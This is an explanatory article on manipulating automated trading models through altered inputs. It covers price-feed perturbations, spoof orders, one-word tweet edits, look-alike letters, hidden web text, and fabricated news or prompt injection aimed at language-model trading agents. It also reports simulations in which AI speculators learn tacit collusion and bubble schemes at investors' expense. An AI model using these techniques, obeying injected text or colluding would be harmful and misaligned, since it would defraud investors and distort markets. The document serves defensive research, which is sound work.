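# Manipulating automated trading decisions through altered inputs: attacks, causes and defences

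## How does an automated trading system decide, and what can an outsider change?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, currencies and other assets by computer program. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the most common form of stock trading. Under European Union law, as summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, but not when a program merely routes orders to an exchange. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, sent national supervisors new guidance on algorithmic trading, which touches on artificial intelligence because so many trading programs now use it (ESMA, 2026).

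Automated trading programs used to follow rules that traders wrote by hand. Many now contain a trained model, whose numerical settings (its weights) come from past data, and some leave the whole decision to a large language model. Often no person checks the order before it goes out. An outsider may therefore be able to influence the orders by changing what the system reads, without breaking into it. An adversarial input is one deliberately altered or written to change a model's decision. The idea comes from image recognition, where the term meant a genuine picture with a tiny change. In trading, it also covers a news report that is entirely made up.

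### One headline, three systems

Shares in Halden Pumps, an invented company, trade at $10.00. On Monday afternoon a news site publishes the headline "Halden Pumps wins five-year contract with Rotterdam port".

A model that takes only prices as input never receives that sentence. The news affects its input only after other traders have acted and moved the price. Nehemya and colleagues describe the usual design as three steps: preprocessing, a prediction model, and rules that turn the prediction into an order. Their version starts from 25 one-minute records, each with four prices and the number of shares traded. Preprocessing reduces these 125 numbers to 17, which describe returns, price swings and trends over five-minute blocks, plus the time of day. The model uses these to predict whether the price will rise or fall in the next five minutes, and the system then follows the rules to buy,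 sell or do nothing.

Other models of this type take as input the limit order book, an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, arranged by price. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) combines the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices into a single average, weighted by the number of shares on order at each price. The model uses one minute of these averages, 6,000 in total, to predict whether the average will be up, down or roughly flat ten seconds later.

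A hybrid system adds the news. The one that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built handles the Halden headline like this:

1. A language model decides which company the headline is about. If it finds none that the system trades, the headline drops out.
2. A sentiment model, which scores a text as good, bad or neutral news for a company, gives the headline a number between −1 and 1.
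3. The system averages all of the day's scores for Halden, then averages the last seven days.
4. A separate model forecasts tomorrow's price from the last 50 days of trading. The forecast enters as an expected percentage change.
5. The system adds the two signals with fixed weights. Above a threshold it buys, below the matching negative threshold it bets on a fall, and in between it stays in cash. The order goes out when the market next opens.

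As a made-up example, suppose the price model's forecast is $10.05, a rise of 0.5% (0.005). The contract headline scores 0.8 and a duller Halden item scores 0.2, so Monday's mean is 0.5. With no news on the six days before (counted as zero), the seven-day average is about 0.071. If the price signal has a weight of 0.8 and the news average a weight of 0.2, the total is 0.004 + 0.014, or about 0.018. This is above the threshold of 0.015, so the system buys on Tuesday morning. If the language model had failed to match the contract headline to Halden, only the duller item would have counted, the total would have been about 0.010, and the system would have stayed in cash.

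The third type is the trading agent, in which a model, usually a large language model, reads market information and issues the orders itself. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, reduce it to a function that takes a snapshot of market data and whatever text the news feed delivers. The function returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, a price at which to take profits and a price at which to cut losses. Their test agent is about 130 lines of code around one call to a language model. The prompt contains the operator's written instructions, including one to trade with the trend, and the day's data: Halden's price, about fifteen other market figures, the current position, the available cash and the news. The model receives all of this as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers.

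Larger designs split the work among several model calls. One gives the roles of analyst, researcher and trader to separate agents, and another lets a single model choose its own tools as it works. The extra calls slow decisions down. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a survey of 15 published designs, reports that the popular TradingAgents system needs more than 240 seconds per decision.

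For manipulation, the important difference between the hybrid and the agent is what determines the influence of the news. In the hybrid, it is a number, 0.2 in the example, which the owner can look up and lower. The agent's prompt contains no such number, so how far one sentence about Halden can outweigh the market figures depends on the model's training, and the owner can find out only by testing the agent.

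### What the model actually receives

Each of these systems works from a simplified record of the market on Monday afternoon. The input representation is the form in which prices, orders or text reach the model, together with the internal features that the model computes from them. This representation can leave out a lot of information, as the order-book average shows. If Halden's order book held only 300 shares wanted at $9.99 and 300 on offer at $10.01, the average would be $10.00. An order to buy 200 more shares at $9.99 would lower the average to $9.9975, so the only number the model receives would fall even though demand for the share had risen.

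A representation is shallow when properties that are easy to change, such as one word or one small order, strongly influence the decision. In text, these properties are mostly surface cues, which are features of form that usually go with a meaning but that a writer can change without changing the facts. For example, "wins" usually goes with good news, so a sentiment model trained on thousands of headlines may well have learned to rely on it. But "Rotterdam port picks Halden Pumps for five-year contract" reports good news without the word, while "Halden Pumps wins more time to repay its debts" contains it and is not obviously good news. Words such as "BREAKING" are similar cues to urgency and reliability. Showing that a given model is shallow requires a test that changes the cue and keeps the facts fixed.

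### What an outsider can reach

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning in much the same way. An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, because a dishonest broker may be able to carry out an attack that a stranger with a social media account cannot.

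Anyone can post on X, Reddit or an investor forum, put up a news page or imitate a press release, and trading systems that scrape such sources will pick some of it up. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can do only this, with no knowledge of the model or its prompt, no access to major news agencies and no money. Anyone with a brokerage account can also place orders, which the exchange passes on to every model that reads the order book. US law bans spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Halden is also an outsider to the funds that trade its shares, and it chooses the wording of its own statements.

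Other attackers need access to the data before it reaches the system. Rizvani and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit a headline before the system receives it, for instance a rogue editor. This attacker knows one stock that the system trades and attacks on only one day. Nehemya and colleagues assume an attacker who alters the price feed itself, which requires a corrupt or hacked broker, or control of the connection between broker and trader. That is a much stronger assumption than the ability to post publicly, and results obtained under it do not show what an ordinary outsider could do.

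Outsiders normally cannot reach some parts of a trading system. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into market intelligence, strategy, the ledger of positions, and execution. False news enters through market intelligence. The researchers also tested rewriting the strategy prompt and inserting invented trades into the ledger, but an attacker would need access to the operator's own files or software to do either. Changing the model's weights requires the same kind of access.

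An outsider who cannot inspect the target model can still develop an attack on a different one. The attack transfers if it also works against the target. If attacks transfer well, keeping a model secret does less to protect it.

### False evidence and prompt injection

Two kinds of hostile text can reach a trading agent through the same news feed. Prompt injection places instructions in a text so that the language model follows them instead of its operator's. For example, a news item about Halden might contain an instruction to ignore the trading rules and sell. A fabricated-news attack, which some papers call information injection, feeds the agent a false but ordinary-looking report, such as one saying that Halden's chief executive resigned this morning.

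An agent that acts on the false resignation story is still following its operator's instruction to weigh the news. Filters that search incoming text for commands will also miss the story because it contains none, as Wang and Saxena point out in their survey. Catching it would require checking whether the executive really resigned, using information beyond the text.

False evidence and instructions overlap in practice. One family of test messages in *Fake News, Real Crashes* lists favourable facts about a company and tells the model to consider only those. Wang and Saxena count these messages as false evidence, although telling the model to ignore everything else is an instruction. Comparisons between the two kinds of attack therefore depend a little on how the researchers classified such messages. Text that a web page hides from human readers may contain either a false claim or a command.

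### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack changes the decision that the system would otherwise have made. To measure it, researchers first record the decision on clean data, the baseline. They then add the hostile input and run the system R times:

ASR = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_R) / R

Here I₁ is 1 if the decision in the first run differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise, and so on up to run R. The runs are repeated because language models choose their words partly at random. Wang and Saxena used ten runs per case in their main test and compared both the action and the number of shares. They also ran the agent 150 times with the same randomness but no attack. The decision never changed, so chance does not explain the successful attacks.

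The formula for attack success rate counts any changed decision, including changes the attacker didn't want. Suppose an agent holds Halden shares and would keep them, and an attacker publishes a false report of a factory fire to make it sell. In ten runs, the agent sells five times, buys more twice and holds three times. The attack success rate is 70%, but the attacker got the intended sale in only 50% of runs. Wang and Saxena defend counting every change by arguing that any change is worth money to somebody. However, their example is an attacker who bets on a price fall before the agent sells, and that attacker would lose money if the agent bought instead. They report direction separately for the part of their test built on imitated market events. The decision changed in 543 of 990 runs (55%), and it changed in the intended direction in 474 (48%). Most of the remaining changes were planned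 purchases that the agent called off.

A targeted attack's success rate can also be higher than the rate at which it changes predictions. Nehemya and colleagues tried to make price models predict a rise, and counted every "rise" prediction on altered data as a success, including those the model would have made anyway. For expensive stocks, this success rate was 91%, while their measure of flipped predictions was 41%. Neither number is wrong, but the 91% is not comparable with attack success rates that count only changed predictions.

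The baseline can also hide weaknesses. An agent that already plans to sell its Halden shares will still sell them after the false fire report. The formula counts this as a failed attack, even though the agent may have believed the report.

### Model error, changed decision, lost money

A sentiment model can misread a headline without changing the trade. In the hybrid example, suppose a reworded headline scores 0.6 instead of 0.8. The total falls from 0.018 to 0.0154, which is still above the threshold, so the system buys Halden as before.

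A changed trade does not always lose money either. If the system fails to match the headline to Halden and stays in cash, and Halden then drops 3% on Tuesday, the error has saved the account a loss. This will happen fairly often, because the forecasts are not very accurate. The price models of Nehemya and colleagues were right about two times in three on clean data, so flipping one of their up-or-down predictions at random would correct a wrong prediction about one time in three.

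An attack's effect can be measured by whether the model's output was wrong, whether the order changed, and how much the account earned compared with the same account left alone. Rizvani and colleagues recorded all three. Their edits lowered returns on average, but in the most favourable case the attacked account finished 4.58 percentage points ahead of the unattacked one. Altering one day's input can also affect months of later results, because money that was not invested in Halden on Tuesday can be invested in something else on Wednesday.

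The comparison with an untouched account is essential because a manipulated system can still make a profit. Yan and colleagues replayed one month of US share prices to an agent that gained 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fabricated news. An owner who saw only the second figure would have had no reason to suspect manipulation. The test covered a single month and left out trading fees, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gap.

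An attacker who invents the fire at Halden earns nothing from the agent's sale itself. To profit, the attacker must already hold a position in Halden shares, and the price must move far enough to cover the cost of that position.

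## Can small changes to prices or orders mislead a trading model?

To mislead a model that takes only prices as input, an attacker has to change those prices, either by tampering with the price feed or by placing orders. Since 2020, researchers have shown that very small changes can flip a forecast. There is much less evidence on whether anyone could make money this way on a real exchange.

### Finding the change that matters most

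Suppose a model forecasts the next one-minute change in the price of Halden Pumps from the last three prices, oldest first:

forecast = −0.2 × p₁ − 0.3 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃

The weights add up to zero, so a constant price gives a forecast of zero. A steadily rising price gives a positive forecast. With prices of $10.00, $10.02 and $10.01, the forecast is −$0.001, a fall of a tenth of a cent, so the system does not buy.

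The gradient gives the amount the forecast moves when each input changes by one unit. For a linear model, it is the same as the weights, which here are −0.2, −0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the attacker can alter each price by at most 0.2 cents, or 0.02% of $10. The forecast rises most if the attacker moves each price by the full 0.2 cents in the direction of its weight's sign, lowering the first two and raising the last. This adds 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.2 cents to the forecast, changing it from a fall of 0.1 cents to a rise of 0.1 cents.

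Random changes of the same size have much less effect, so a model can cope well with noise and still be easy to fool on purpose. Of the eight ways to move each of the three prices up or down by 0.2 cents, only two flip this forecast. The difference grows with the number of inputs. With 100 equally weighted inputs, well-chosen changes all push the forecast in the same direction, while random ones mostly cancel out and typically have about a tenth of the effect.

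In a neural network, the gradient depends on the current inputs, so the attacker uses it to change the inputs slightly, recomputes it, and repeats until the forecast flips or the total change reaches the allowed limit. To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the model's internal settings or a substitute model they have trained.

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) measures the allowed change relative to the share price, because one share is an arbitrary quantity of a company. Attackers have reason to keep changes small because large ones cost more and are easier to notice.

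Timing is a harder constraint, because the calculation above altered two past prices. Someone who controls the data feed can do that, but a trader can affect only the current price and later ones. If a trader bought enough Halden shares to raise the latest price by one cent, the forecast would rise to +0.4 cents and the attack would also work. But the trader would then own the shares and might have to sell them at a loss.

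### Tampering with the price feed

Nehemya and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the data feed. Even then, the attacker cannot compute a gradient for prices that do not exist yet, and the market moves before the calculation is finished. The researchers therefore computed a single fixed pattern of changes in advance, which the attacker adds to whatever data comes in.

The researchers computed the patterns from 120 samples, each 25 minutes long, taken from three trading days in January 2018, and tested them on data from the following six weeks. The targets were three neural networks of different designs that made forecasts for the shares of Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple. The average change was about 0.02% of the price, or 3.6 cents for a group of shares with an average price of $141.

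On clean data, the models predicted a rise in about half of the samples. When the attacker knew the model, altered data raised this to more than 92% on average, while random changes of the same size moved it by no more than two percentage points. In a wider test on 15 stocks, the computed patterns flipped about 40% to 44% of predictions, compared with 16% to 18% for random changes.

The effect faded over the weeks and was weakest from 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply. A pattern computed in calm conditions was apparently less effective at making falling prices look like the start of a rise.

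Attacks worked almost as well when the attacker did not know the model. On IBM and Apple, patterns computed for one network produced "rise" predictions from the other two in 93% to 95% of samples. However, all three networks used the same training data and the same code for turning raw prices into inputs, and Nehemya and colleagues think the shared code probably explains the result. The result therefore suggests a risk for people who download the same open-source trading program, but is much weaker evidence of a risk to a firm that has built its own.

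The researchers also tested defences, giving the defender an unrealistic advantage by revealing the attack pattern in advance. A detector that compared new data with the most similar known examples still missed the altered samples. A neural-network detector caught more of them but raised many false alarms, and both detectors got worse over time. Retraining the forecasting models on altered data made them harder to fool but worse at forecasting.

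Their last suggestion was to buy the same data from several brokers and compare it. This costs more, and unaltered feeds sometimes differ because of errors and small delays. It still looks like the best of these defences, since the attack depends on one feed differing from what the rest of the market receives. A regulator could make the same comparison afterwards, without time pressure.

The tests covered only shares that cost more than $100. On a $10 Halden share, a 0.02% change is a fifth of a cent, which a feed that rounds to whole cents could not transmit.

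### Placing orders, and what they cost

Goldblum and colleagues studied an attacker who can only place orders and has no access to anyone's data feed. They trained three kinds of model on order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019: a linear model, a plain neural network and a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time. The models chose among three possible answers and were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a small advantage, but profitable forecasting models often beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

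The attacker could add whole shares at the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices. A simulation kept each added order in the book until somebody traded at that price, and then counted the order as filled. Goldblum and colleagues measured the burden on the attacker in three ways:

- **Cost** is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, leaving out fees.
- **Capital** is the money that the attacker would need if every order were filled.
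- **Relative size** is the number of added shares as a percentage of all shares on order.

The attack cost less than $1 on average, because few orders were filled within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. The capital required was a tighter limit than the cost, so the researchers capped it at $100,000. The results for the plain neural network were as follows.

| Share | Accuracy on clean data | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Average capital, computed orders | Relative size |
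|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | 36.9% | −3.2 points | −27.0 points | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 | 2.4% |

The random orders did little damage even with a budget of more than $2 million. The attack worked less well on Nvidia than on Ford because Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. Adding even one Nvidia share was a coarse step, so the attacker could not make the fine adjustments needed to follow the gradient.

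Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could carry out this version of the attack. The attacker would need to know the model's internal settings, the correct answer and the whole minute of order-book data before placing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which the attacker computes one sequence of orders from historical data and a substitute model, then uses it on later data without adjustment.

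A sequence computed on the plain network for Ford added 0.8% to the shares on order. It fooled the linear model 12% of the time, the plain network 36% and the recurrent network 40%. The recurrent network had looked relatively resistant in the first test, probably because its gradients were uninformative, which did not matter when the sequence was computed on another model.

These percentages are based only on samples that the model had classified correctly and whose correct answer was not the one the attacker wanted. Such samples make up roughly a quarter of the total, since the models were right little more than a third of the time.

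Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that small, computed changes can mislead models that use financial data, but they used small networks and measured only the effect on forecasts, not the losses of a trading account under attack.

### From a wrong forecast to a losing trade

*Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) traced how forecast errors affected the trading account. The system forecast the daily price change of eight large US companies from past prices and 13 features of Twitter posts, such as the average sentiment score and the number of posts. It bought when the market opened and sold at the close whenever the forecast was above a threshold. The attack used gradients to adjust the Twitter features, keeping each within its historical range, and left the prices unchanged.

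The losses depended heavily on the trading rule. One attack on the forecasts for Autodesk raised a standard measure of forecast error by 20%. Under this attack, a system that bought on any positive forecast lost 8.5% over the test period instead of 11.3%. A more cautious system, which waited for an unusually large forecast gain, lost 6.6% instead of gaining 2.2%.

An attack sometimes cancels a trade that would have lost money, as in the Halden example. More trades are not necessarily worse either. When Deza and colleagues pushed up the forecasts for Charter Communications, the system that bought on any positive forecast traded on 75% of days instead of 40%, and its average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. Multiplying trading frequency by average return gives almost the same total return in both cases, before trading costs. Fees on nearly twice as many trades would probably have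 left the attacked account behind.

Before they studied headlines, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov ran a similar end-to-end test with prices in *The Ephemeral Threat* (2025). They assumed an attacker with realistic limits who makes small, short-lived changes to the input prices. These changes led a previously profitable system to make worse trades and earn less. Together with the results of Deza and colleagues, this suggests that price attacks can reduce trading profits, but that the forecasting model's error rate is a poor measure of the financial damage.

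### When a stable score means little

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested trading agents built on large language models on six cryptocurrency trading tasks based on historical prices, under four conditions. The first used unaltered data. The second added random noise to the prices, with a standard deviation of 2%, and occasional jumps in trading volume. The third combined noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range and then returns. The fourth added false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

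The score, from 0 to 100, combined total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest loss along the way. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models and ran one of them again with extended thinking, giving 13 sets of results. In eight of the 13, the score stayed between 32 and about 34 under all four conditions.

Yuan and colleagues think these agents' flat scores more likely mean that they hardly traded, or bought once and held, than that they resisted manipulation well. Ignoring price signals protects an agent from false ones but also prevents it from profiting from true ones. The explanation is plausible, though they infer it from the scores rather than from a record of the trades.

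GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored about 47 on clean data and changed little under manipulation, so a model can apparently trade actively and still be stable. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, had the highest score on clean data, 62.7. Its score fell to 34.2 with noise and 55.2 with the planted signals, so plain noise hurt it far more than the signals designed to mislead it.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models, because each model ran once on only six tasks. Four of the five models outside the flat group scored higher with the planted signals than on clean data, which may be chance. Yuan and colleagues also used the same manipulations for every model, whereas Nehemya and Goldblum searched for the changes most harmful to a particular one. In those earlier studies, computed changes did more harm than random ones, which suggests that such a search could find weaknesses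 that this test missed.

### Which attacks would work on a real exchange?

People were misleading other traders with false orders, a practice called spoofing, long before anyone used gradients to attack trading models. Suppose a trader wants to sell Halden shares for more than the current price. The trader places large buy orders slightly below that price, with no intention of buying. Others take these orders for real demand and raise their own bids. The trader then sells to them and cancels the buy orders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in the US.

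Goldblum and colleagues describe spoof orders as adversarial inputs made by hand. Their algorithm put many orders at the outer edges of the book, much as a spoofer would, although nobody had programmed it to spoof. But software may not respond to such orders as a person does, because a large buy order usually lowers the order-book average that the researchers' models use.

The computed version is harder to carry out on a real exchange than in a replay of old data, because other traders respond to the attacker's orders and the order book soon differs from the one for which the attacker computed the sequence. Nehemya and colleagues argue for this reason that the attack could work only on shares that trade rarely. Yet Goldblum and colleagues had most success with the cheap and heavily traded shares of Ford and General Electric. If both are right, the attack may be practical on few shares.

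Other traders can also take the attacker's money. *Adversarial trading* (2021) reports a simulation with 40 investors and a market maker, which continually offers to buy and sell and adjusts its prices to the balance of orders. Adding an adversarial trader consistently reduced the market maker's profits. The adversary also lost about 50,000 on average in the simulation's currency, while the average investor's loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000. These results suggest that reducing a market maker's profits is easier than profiting from the attack, but the adversary was not designed to make a profit, so a better strategy may exist.

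Surveillance also makes manipulation harder. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman (2020) in which a spoofing strategy successfully adapted to evade a series of improving detectors, but the orders that escaped detection were less effective at misleading other traders.

An attack that moves the real price avoids some of these difficulties. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a model of a market with a few well-informed speculators and many investors who buy because the price has been rising. A third group would normally trade against mispricing but has too little money to correct it. The speculators buy heavily at the same time, and the trend-followers push the price up further. The speculators then sell together at the inflated price, and the price crashes. The scheme also works in reverse, with a price that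 is too low.

In theory, the scheme should be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever failed to cooperate. Yet in simulations where trend-following was strong, AI speculators learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, together with a component for planning ahead.

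In an earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that AI speculators learned to keep their joint profits high without any agreement. According to slides by Goldstein (2026), the speculators did so by trading less aggressively against each other. In the later work, they learned to trade aggressively together, at other investors' expense.

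Both results come from simulated markets. However, the scheme avoids the weakest assumption in the work on price feeds, because the speculators do not need access to anyone's data. Every price the victim receives is genuine, so comparing feeds from several brokers would not reveal the scheme.

Trading agents could easily be among the victims. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated auction expected price movements to continue and gave the most weight to recent ones. Wang and Saxena's test agent had a written instruction to trade with the trend. An owner can delete such an instruction, but the tendency that Ouyang and Sui observed may be harder to remove.

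## Can edits that a human reader would miss change a trade?

Changing text can be cheaper than changing a price, which requires money or access to a data feed. An attacker may also be able to change a headline without a human reader noticing anything wrong.

### One word in a copied tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three small neural networks (Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM) that each used past prices and tweets to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The simulated attacker could not edit other people's tweets but could quote them in new ones. It posted a near-copy of a genuine tweet with one word replaced, and the model received both versions.

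For example, a tweet about the mining company BHP announced a spin-off, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". An altered copy replaced "filled" with "exercised". When this copy was added to its input, Stocknet predicted a fall instead of a rise.

The attacker had to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement from a list of near-synonyms. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers gave each option a continuous weight. They used the model's gradient to adjust the weights to make the forecast worse, then kept the options with the highest weights. A second method searched for the tweet and the word one after the other.

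The tests used tweets and prices for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attack flipped 12% to 20% of correct predictions, depending on the model and the search method. Random word swaps flipped about 5% for two of the models and 12% for FinLSTM. Changing more words or copying more tweets made the attack only slightly more effective.

In a trading simulation lasting about two years, an investor bought the shares that Stocknet predicted would rise and sold them a day later. The investor's $10,000 shrank to $7,500 without the attack and to $4,300 with it. Xie and colleagues call this a 32% additional loss, measured against the starting money. The attacked account finished 43% below the unattacked one. The additional loss must have come from many tweets, because one tweet could affect only a one-day position that was usually a fraction of the portfolio. Even without the attack, the strategy lost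 a quarter of the money, so few investors would have kept using it.

In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, one of the researchers says that an attacker does not need access to the investor's model. The experiment does not show this, because the search used the gradients of the models it attacked. The researchers also told IBM Research that traders probably did not use these academic models directly, but they thought the models traders did use were similar enough to share the weakness.

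Readers would probably also notice the edits. In the published examples, "Mover and Shakers" became "Shoulder and Shakers", and "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks". The first looks like a mistake, and the second changes the meaning. The near-synonyms came from a measure of which words appear in similar contexts, but such words are often not interchangeable.

Later attacks produce more fluent text. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find a string of tokens that misled the target model, then had a second language model turn the string into natural-sounding text. Adding this text to financial posts and news sentences changed the label given by FinBERT, a sentiment model trained on financial text, in up to 93.4% of cases. This rate doesn't measure trading losses. The added text can also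 carry its own meaning, so the model may be right to change its label.

### Look-alike letters and hidden text

Other edits don't change how the text looks. A computer stores each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is 97, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is 1072. Such lookalike characters are called homoglyphs (*Data interference*, 2025). If someone replaces the "a" in "Halden Pumps" with the Cyrillic letter, a person still reads "Halden Pumps", but the model receives an unfamiliar string.

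Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bad Characters* that such edits can badly mislead language software. When they replaced one letter in "paypal" with a lookalike, Google Translate turned the company's name into a Russian word for "father". Many models replace a character outside their vocabulary with a marker for "unknown", which loses the information the character carried. Boucher and colleagues also used control characters that reverse the order in which text appears on screen, so that a reader saw the account number 1234 while the translation program received 4321. The same trick could presumably give a trading model the wrong profit figure.

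An attacker can also hide text on a web page using the instructions that control how the page is displayed. These can stop the browser from showing a passage or set its font size to zero. A person won't see the passage, but a program that copies all the text on the page will pick it up.

### One altered day in 14 months

Rizvani and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on their hybrid system, with FinBERT scoring the headlines. The system traded shares in ten large US companies: Google, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Eli Lilly, JPMorgan Chase and Exxon Mobil. The simulation started with $1 million, included trading costs and ran from February 2024 to April 2025. Without an attack, the account gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only price forecasts.

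In each trial, the researchers edited one day's headlines about one company and reran the whole 14 months. They did this for every company and every day with news, about 8,000 trials in total across the two edits.

The first edit replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic lookalikes, so that the system could not match the headline to the company and ignored it. In "Nvidia", only the final "a" had a suitable lookalike. Of nine Nvidia headlines on 1 August 2024, the system matched eight to the company before the edit and none after it.

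Across all trials, 5,957 of 6,012 edited headlines (99.1%) failed to match. This count seems to include headlines the system would have missed anyway, since its accuracy on clean headlines was 90% in a separate comparison. If so, the edits account for about 89 of the 99.1 percentage points. Every trial changed at least one trading decision. On average, the 14-month return fell by 3.67 percentage points, or about $36,700. In the worst case, an edit to Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, it fell by 17.7 points, though the account still made a small profit.

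The second edit added a hidden phrase about losses and layoffs. It flipped the sign of 65.6% of sentiment scores and lowered the final return in 77.3% of trials. The average change was −3.18 points. As with the first edit, the worst case was a loss of 17.7 points for Tesla on 28 February. Perhaps both edits made the system miss the same profitable trade.

### How one day affects later trades

The hidden phrase changed the average score of the nine Nvidia headlines on 1 August from 0.50 to −0.89. Since the system averages sentiment over seven days, this lowered the average by about 0.20 for a week. With the weight of 0.2 from the Halden example, the combined signal would fall by 0.04. One day's headlines could therefore move the system from buying to betting on a fall, because the thresholds for the two were only 0.03 apart in that example.

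The effect outlasts that week because, as with Halden, the system can put the unspent cash into other shares. The profits or losses on those shares determine how much it can invest next time, so the attacked and unattacked accounts can keep diverging.

An attack can also help its victim this way, since the other shares may do better. The victim's largest gain, 4.58 points, came from hiding Nvidia headlines on 29 February 2024, one day after the worst case. Both dates fall in the first month of the simulation, so a changed trade had more than a year to affect later ones.

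The average loss is surprisingly large. All the news together added 11.3 points to the system's return, yet hiding one company's news for one day lowered the return by 3.67 points on average, almost a third as much. If each day's news were worth that much, the total benefit would have been far larger than 11.3 points. Perhaps almost any change to an early trade alters the trades that follow, and the account that wasn't attacked happened to be lucky. Rizvani and colleagues compared each attacked account only with the clean one. Changing a random trade instead would show how much of the loss was due to the attack.

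### Which models noticed the edits?

The researchers then replaced FinBERT with nine other language models. The table shows eight of the ten systems, including the original. "Change in return" is the average size of the change in percentage points, counting gains and losses alike, so it overstates the average loss.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, clean | Headlines matched, look-alike letters | Change in return, look-alike letters | Scores reversed by hidden text | Change in return, hidden text |
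|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% | 88.4% | 0.5 | 40.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% | 50.0% | 2.0 | 43.0% | 2.1 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% | 46.4% | 2.2 | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% | 36.0% | 2.6 | 45.0% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 91.3% | 12.1% | 3.8 | 86.0% | 3.9 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% | 12.8% | 4.0 | 84.0% | 4.1 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% | 11.2% | 3.9 | 85.0% | 4.0 |
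| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% | 0.9% | 4.5 | 65.6% | 3.2 |

OpenAI's o3 was by far the most resistant. Rizvani and colleagues say its ability to reason let it recognise the Cyrillic letters and correct for them. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro and GPT-5 also reason and lost about half of their matches. The three models built for finance earned the most on clean headlines and were among the easiest to mislead, though a single 14-month period is weak evidence of a general trade-off between earnings and resistance.

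Some of the financial results are hard to reconcile with the results for the models. Hidden text reversed 46% of GPT-4o mini's scores and left its average score almost unchanged, yet the account's return changed by 3.6 points on average. For o3 Pro, hidden text reversed 86% of scores, but the average change in return was only 2.4 points. In the look-alike test, the reported share of days affected is identical to the drop in the share of headlines matched for nine of the ten models. These measure different things, so one set of numbers may be a copying error. The matching results are probably more reliable than the financial comparison between models.

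All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But an attacker can also look for characters that a particular model fails to recognise. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models recognise and correct many look-alike characters. The study also found some that people could read easily but the models could not, including a version of the digit 7 that Gemini failed to identify.

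### Would the edits reach a real trading system?

The researchers edited genuine headlines from the news vendor Refinitiv just before the headlines entered the system. They did not publish an altered page and follow it through to a trade. An attacker would have to write the article, control the site that published it or intercept it on its way to the system. For a company that publishes its own news, writing the article is the easiest option. Halden, for instance, could issue a statement about falling sales that hides its name from trading systems.

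The edit would also have to survive any text processing. Rizvani and colleagues tested four popular tools for extracting text from web pages, using their default settings in mid-2025. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four corrected look-alike letters. The researchers also judged three trading tools, Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, to be vulnerable because they did little or no cleaning, and warned their maintainers. The defaults show only that users of these tools need to add their own cleaning, which some firms may already do.

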